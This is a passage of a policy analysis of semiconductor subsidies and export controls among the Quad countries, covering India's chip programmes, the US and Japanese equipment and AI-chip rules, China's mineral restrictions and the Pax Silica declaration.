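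Micron's plant in Sanand, Gujarat, cost $2.75 billion, of which the central government was to pay 50%, Gujarat 20% and Micron up to $825 million, according to Reuters' *Micron confirms up to $825 million investment in India chip facility*. It opened in February 2026 and turns wafers from Micron's factories elsewhere into finished memory products, but does not make wafers itself (Micron, 2026).

The largest project is the fab that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera, also in Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's PSMC. narendramodi.in's *Giant leap for India Semiconductor Mission* puts the investment at ₹910 billion and the capacity at 50,000 wafers a month, and lists 28-nanometre chips and power-management chips among the products. If the whole cost qualified for support, the central government's half would use about 60% of the first phase's original budget.

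The Indian government expects to commission its first fab in 2028, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. It had approved twelve units by July 2026, nine of them for packaging. *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026) reports that five Indian plants had begun commercial production by mid-September. All five do assembly, test and packaging. India has therefore gained capacity quickly in the last steps of production, but has no large commercial fab in operation yet.

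India's cabinet approved a second phase of chip subsidies in July 2026 with ₹1.275 trillion, about $13.5 billion, and the ministry notified it on 31 August. The central government's share of the cost of a silicon fab falls to 40%. To qualify, a company must invest at least ₹200 billion and be able to process 40,000 wafers a month, according to the India Semiconductor Mission. Electronics For You reported that officials expect state governments to add about half that amount, which would bring public support to around 60%. That is about ten percentage points less than in the first phase, but still far above the usual American grant. The government will also pay 30% of the cost of plants that make chipmaking machines and materials, which received little support in the first phase.

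In *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right*, Kotasthane (2026) welcomes most of this but doubts that the mission has enough staff and expertise to run ten kinds of support, some of which involve taking shares in start-ups. Under one clause he describes, a state body will co-own the designs of chips for defence and other strategic uses. Co-ownership protects India if another country cuts off supplies through export controls, but it will probably deter venture capitalists, who want a company to own its designs outright. Kotasthane had earlier argued for a Quad partnership on the grounds that no country can supply itself, which is hard to reconcile with the new phase's stated goal of a "self-reliant" industry.

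### What Australia contributes

Australia has no comparable programme for fabs, but it subsidises minerals, including some that chipmakers use. From July 2027 companies can claim a tax credit for 10% of the cost of processing critical minerals in Australia, and the government has set aside A$1.2 billion for a strategic reserve.

Its most relevant project for chips is a gallium plant that the American company Alcoa and Japan's Sojitz are developing at an alumina refinery in Western Australia. Gallium is used in some power, radio and optical chips, and China produces nearly all of the world's supply. The American, Australian and Japanese governments agreed to back the plant, which could supply up to 10% of world demand. This is close to what advocates of a Quad chip partnership wanted, but Washington and Canberra announced their support in October 2025 under a bilateral minerals agreement,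 and India is not involved.

### Did the Quad's mapping guide the money?

There is no public evidence that any government used the Quad's mapping to allocate chip subsidies. The mapping is also unlikely to have strongly influenced the design of the programmes, given their dates. Congress had authorised the American grants before the Quad launched its initiative in September 2021. Japan amended its 5G law and India notified the first phase of its programme in December 2021, five months before the leaders announced that the mapping was complete.

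The published rules for choosing individual projects give no sign that officials consulted the map. Congress told the Commerce Department to prioritise gaps in the "domestic supply chain". The criteria that GAO lists for recent American awards include security of supply, commercial viability, finances, technical readiness and benefits to workers, but not the needs of allies. India's published criteria for a silicon fab cover the plant's size and technology and the applicant's revenue. The confidential map may still have influenced officials' judgement, but outsiders cannot tell.

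The Quad leaders mentioned subsidies in their 2021 joint statement, which recognised the importance of "government support measures and policies that are transparent and market-oriented". The phrase requires nothing specific of members because it does not cap support, oblige them to tell each other about it, or define "market-oriented".

The leaders' phrase fits the three programmes unevenly as a standard of good conduct. All three governments publish a fair amount about whom they pay and how much, although Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones that Commerce dropped. "Market-oriented" is harder to apply to a plant for which taxpayers cover 70% of the cost, or to a chipmaker whose largest shareholder is the state. Supporters could reply that these companies must still find customers, and that Japan has deliberately limited its votes in Rapidus. The leaders probably meant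 the phrase as a contrast with China rather than as a rule for one another, but this is an inference.

### Where the programmes compete, and where they fit together

Competition is clearest in the most advanced chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel in the United States and Rapidus in Japan, all subsidised by governments, want orders from a small number of large customers. Each new plant makes the world less dependent on Taiwan, but if Rapidus can't win enough orders, Japanese taxpayers will bear much of the loss. The American grants were openly meant to offset lower production costs elsewhere, and generous subsidies in Japan and India widen that cost gap.

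Micron has support from all three governments, including up to ¥192 billion that Japan approved in 2023 for the company's memory plant in Hiroshima. The plants mostly do different work, so the governments may not be bidding against one another for the company. The Indian plant packages wafers that Micron makes elsewhere, a step the company would otherwise carry out in another country.

India's fab also fills a gap in the American programme because it will make older chips, which receive only a small part of the American subsidies. Tata announced partnerships with several Japanese companies for the fab at the SEMICON India trade event in September 2026. Fujifilm is to invest about ₹7 billion in a materials plant at Dholera, Sumitomo Chemical will supply photoresists and other chemicals, and Sojitz will help with logistics, according to WebIndia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics'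 Dholera Fab* (2026). Nexperia, whose dispute had stopped car production a year earlier, is preparing to have some of its transistors made at the fab.

Commercial interest is enough to explain these arrangements, though they also match the complementary strengths that Quad leaders often mention. A new fab needs chemicals, Japanese companies sell them, and India is offering, in the second phase of its subsidies, to pay part of the cost of making them locally.

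### Agreements in pairs

Government help for such projects has mostly been bilateral. The United States and India signed a memorandum on a semiconductor supply chain and innovation partnership on 10 March 2023. It refers directly to the CHIPS Act and the India Semiconductor Mission, which links it more clearly to the subsidy programmes than anything the Quad has published. It also sets up a channel for discussing supply chains, research and skills. Micron announced its Indian plant three months later, but India's subsidy would have been a strong attraction even without the memorandum.

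Japan and India signed their semiconductor agreement in July 2023. It runs for five years and covers design, manufacturing, equipment research, supply resilience and training. In February 2024 India approved a ₹76 billion packaging plant that the Indian company CG Power planned with Japan's Renesas and a Thai partner. The plant is one of the five now in production. As with Micron, the timing suggests a link but does not show that the agreement led to the project.

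On 21 September 2024, the day of the Quad's Wilmington summit, Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi met separately from the other two leaders and announced a third agreement, for a fab in India that would make infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips. These chips are used in sensors, communications and power equipment. The Indian companies Bharat Semi and 3rdiTech were to work on the fab with the US Space Force, with support from the India Semiconductor Mission. It was not a Quad project, since Australia and Japan had no role.

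That fab had apparently not won central approval by July 2026. The only silicon carbide fab among the twelve units that PMIndia counts belongs to a different company, SiCSem. The partners may still be pursuing theirs, since a defence project might follow another route.

The Quad Investors Network is not publicly known to have arranged or financed any semiconductor investment. The known funding for the largest projects in Japan and India comes from companies and governments. Banks will also contribute if Rapidus gets its loans.

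## Export controls on China, and where the Quad's members differ

Governments use subsidies to build chip capacity at home. The United States and Japan also try to limit the capacity China can build through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Each country wrote its controls under its own law, outside the Quad.

### How the American controls work

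The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the basic rules on 7 October 2022. They cover advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and goods that foreign companies produce with American technology.

The chip rules apply to processors powerful enough to train large AI models. At first, a company needed a licence to sell China a chip that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast the chip exchanged data with others. BIS would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, then made versions of its chips for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit, which brought those versions under the export controls.

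The equipment rules depend on what the buyer makes. An American company needs a licence to supply a Chinese fab that produces logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or the denser kinds of memory. American citizens and residents also need one to support production there, including by servicing machines the fab already owns. In its 2023 revision, BIS added more types of equipment and extended the requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

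The part on foreign-made goods reaches furthest. American law does not ordinarily apply when a Taiwanese company sells a chip to a Chinese one, but under the "foreign direct product rule" it does if the seller made the chip with American software, technology or machines. Nearly every advanced fab uses some of these, so TSMC needs an American licence to ship a controlled chip to China.

Washington has since eased one control and restated another. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that sellers must meet strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States. On 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, dates that requirement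 to November 2023. Even so, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have bought advanced Nvidia chips without licences through their units in countries such as Malaysia.

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a foreign data centre without owning any chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the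 threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. For similar reasons, the agency now also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

### Japan's controls on equipment

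American equipment controls would have achieved much less if Chinese fabs could have bought Japanese or Dutch machines instead. In January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an arrangement on chipmaking equipment. The three governments did not publish its terms, so each country's commitments have to be inferred from the rules that followed.

Japan announced its rules on 31 March 2023 and put them into force on 23 July. They added 23 types of equipment to its control list, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films, printing patterns and etching. Exporters need an individual licence for most destinations, China among them, while a simpler procedure applies to 42 countries and territories. The industry ministry did not name China, and its minister said that the government had no particular country in mind. The Dutch followed in September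 with controls on some of ASML's older but still advanced lithography machines. (They had already kept the company's extreme ultraviolet scanners out of China.)

Japanese equipment makers had a lot to lose from export controls, since China bought about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in early 2024. But Japan kept control of the licensing. When the United States applied its foreign direct product rule to more kinds of equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls.

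This arrangement included the Netherlands, which is not in the Quad, and left out Australia and India, which are.

### What the Quad's texts contain on export controls

None of the commitments on chips that the Quad published in 2021, 2022 and 2024 requires a member to restrict exports. The leaders came closest in a separate set of technology principles from September 2021, which called the illicit transfer or theft of technology a common problem that governments should address but did not set out any controls.

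The later texts are similar. In the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), issued in New Delhi that May, the ministers endorsed only one trade ban, the United Nations embargo on arms to and from North Korea. The leaders' press release of 17 November contains no commitment on export controls either. The fullest account of the Atlanta meeting in October, Jha's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* (2026), reports a plan to find chokepoints but no agreement to restrict sales.

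When the Quad mentions export restrictions, it criticises them. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Australia, the leaders expressed "grave concerns about economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions". The statement came one day after BIS put its data-centre rule on public display and two days before the rule took effect.

### How the January 2025 rule ranked the members

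The clearest example of Washington treating Quad members differently is the "AI Diffusion Rule", which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

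Australia and Japan were among 18 close partners that could import the chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were almost entirely excluded. India was in the middle group with most other countries, each of which had a quota equal to about 50,000 H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's quota by reaching an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count toward the quota.

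A company in Osaka or Sydney could therefore have planned a very large data centre without a national limit, while one in Mumbai would have competed with other Indian buyers for a share of the quota. American cloud companies approved by BIS could have avoided much of this problem, because they could have placed up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country without counting against that country's quota. The rule would have been hardest on Indian companies that wanted to own large data centres.

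The ranking roughly followed alliances, though some NATO members, such as Poland, were also in the middle group. Australia and Japan, unlike India, have defence treaties with the United States. India was not in the top group, even though it had joined the other three four months earlier in promising to make better use of their complementary strengths in chips.

The quotas never came into force. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The administration formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, as part of the data-centre rule, and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. India is not one of the five countries for which BIS added licence requirements that month.

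| | Own controls on chips or chipmaking equipment | Group in the January 2025 rule | Signed the Pax Silica declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, equipment and foreign-made goods, since October 2022 | Issued the rule | December 2025 |
| Japan | 23 types of equipment, since July 2023 | Top | December 2025 |
| Australia | No chip-specific measure on Japan's scale publicly known | Top | December 2025 |
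| India | No chip-specific measure on Japan's scale publicly known | Middle, with a quota | February 2026 |

Australia and India make very little of the equipment that the American and Japanese rules cover, so they have less to control. Both also have reasons to avoid joining a campaign against China. China is Australia's largest export market, and India does not want its industrial policy tied to Washington's.

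### China's controls on minerals

China has its own export controls on materials whose supply it dominates. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Germanium is used in optical fibre, infrared lenses and some fast chips. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, while companies waited for licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year, and whether it has extended the suspension is unconfirmed.

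The controls on rare earths did more visible damage. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven of these metals and of magnets made from them, whatever the destination. Chipmakers need some of these materials. Yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines, and strong magnets drive the motors that position wafers. But carmakers ran short first. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. Suzuki's Indian subsidiary reportedly cut its early production targets for an electric car by about two-thirds.

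China suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a maritime dispute, as Curtis notes in *The Quad’s role in shifting to resilient technology supply chains*. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China barred exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they would serve the Japanese military. India depends on China for critical minerals, according to *Quad calls out export curbs, Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), and has much less refining or magnet-making capacity than Japan. Australia is better placed because it mines rare earths, and Chinese restrictions can bring its producers new customers.

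The Quad's foreign ministers responded by launching a Critical Minerals Initiative in Washington on 1 July 2025. In May 2026 they added the framework that is meant to raise up to $20 billion and guide how the four governments coordinate investment in mining, processing and recycling. In Atlanta they concentrated on recycling. Jha reports that they want to recover minerals from discarded electronics and scrap, and will look at simpler customs procedures for moving such waste across borders. The American contribution of $10 million is for plants in India and Southeast Asia.

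Recycling is a sensible place to start because a recovery plant can usually open sooner than a mine. But $10 million will not pay for much refining, and scrap can replace only part of what China supplies. The larger sum would matter more if the governments and investors provide it.

### Pax Silica

Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Israel and the United States signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). India did not sign until 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi.

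The declaration is a statement of intentions, with no budget, quotas or duty for the signatories to supply one another. The signatories encourage partnerships across the technology supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They intend to cooperate on investment security and to respond to practices such as dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

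The declaration goes further than the Quad's chip texts in one respect. The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies" from undue access. Export controls are an obvious example of such policies, although the declaration does not name them. The word "respective" leaves each government free to decide what to control. Signing also does not protect a country from American controls. Singapore was one of the first signatories, and eleven months later BIS added it to the list of places that need licences for advanced AI chips.

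The Quad's ministers called Pax Silica "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda" in May 2026. In October they mentioned it again alongside their new AI assistance for the region, but Jha's account suggests the two are loosely connected. The ministers described AI and initiatives such as Pax Silica as important to future growth, but nothing indicates that a country must sign the declaration to receive help. They also did not say how much each member would contribute. They used the American term "Super Intelligence", with a footnote explaining that it means artificial intelligence in the other three countries.

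ORF America judged after the New Delhi meeting that Pax Silica "appears to have subsumed" AI cooperation among small groups of countries. The meeting's joint statement supports this for chips, since it mentions semiconductors only once, in the paragraph on Pax Silica, and does not mention the Quad's mapping or contingency network. Pax Silica's membership is also more useful for cooperation on chips than the Quad's, because it includes South Korea, a leading maker of memory chips. However, Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign in December.

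Pax Silica has probably replaced the Quad as the main forum in which these governments discuss chips, but it does not yet duplicate the specific jobs the Quad set itself. In October the Quad's ministers announced their own search for chokepoints, and the Pax Silica declaration contains no equivalent of that search or of an early-warning channel. If the Quad's officials do find a chokepoint in South Korea, for instance, they would have good reason to raise it through Pax Silica.

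### Is the Quad's chip work aimed at China?

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in Atlanta that the Quad was not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition". But he also told reporters that the behaviour the ministers objected to was "coming repetitively from one country", according to Shalal. In *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, Jacob (2026) read the joint statement as a response to China, and so did Chinese commentators.

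Rubio's denial holds up if "anti-China" means withholding goods or technology from China, because no Quad text on chips commits the members to do that. It is less convincing if the phrase includes efforts to depend less on China. In New Delhi the ministers stressed "the need to avoid reliance on any one country" in a paragraph that singled out critical minerals, and for gallium and rare earths that country is China. The chip mapping has a broader purpose, since a good map would also help if an earthquake in Taiwan or a fire at a Japanese chemical plant stopped production.

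Chinese critics accuse the Quad of applying a double standard. Deng and Chu (2026) collected several versions of this criticism in *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*. Chen Hong of East China Normal University argued that Washington describes its own export controls as national security measures but China's as economic coercion. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that the United States subsidises its chip industry while accusing China of undermining market rules.

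This has some force against the United States. Washington and Beijing both restrict goods in which they are strong, cite national security, and have relaxed controls during trade negotiations. Washington can answer that it restricts particular advanced chips and tools, whereas China's rare-earth licences held up ordinary car production in countries with no chip controls against China. This difference is real, but Washington's January 2025 quotas would also have restricted countries that had done nothing to threaten the United States.

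The charge is weaker against the Quad as a group, because Australia and India did not write the American rules, and one of those rules would have restricted India. But all four governments complained about "arbitrary" export restrictions without defining the term. A definition, such as one that required notice, published criteria and a way to appeal, would let outsiders judge American and Chinese controls by the same test.

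Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, asked in the same article who disrupted supply chains first. The American controls of October 2022 came before China's gallium licences, but China had already cut off rare-earth exports in 2010, so the answer depends on how far back one looks.

Curtis, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for combining restrictions with cooperation. In a paper written for a Quad technology dialogue in September 2023, Curtis argues that the United States will probably keep restricting China's access to advanced chips but cannot build trusted supply chains alone. Curtis also states the motive more openly than the governments do, describing the Quad's aim as supply chains "immune to Chinese coercion" and calling reduced reliance on China an unstated goal of its clean-energy work.

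The history of the equipment controls supports the first half of that argument, since the American rules needed Japan's help to work well. It gives less support to organising such help through the Quad, because Washington obtained it through a separate arrangement with Tokyo and The Hague. Curtis also advised Washington to consult its partners closely as it introduced new restrictions, but no Quad text on chips requires this. BIS is accepting public comments on its latest rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. It is unconfirmed whether Washington consulted the other Quad governments beforehand.
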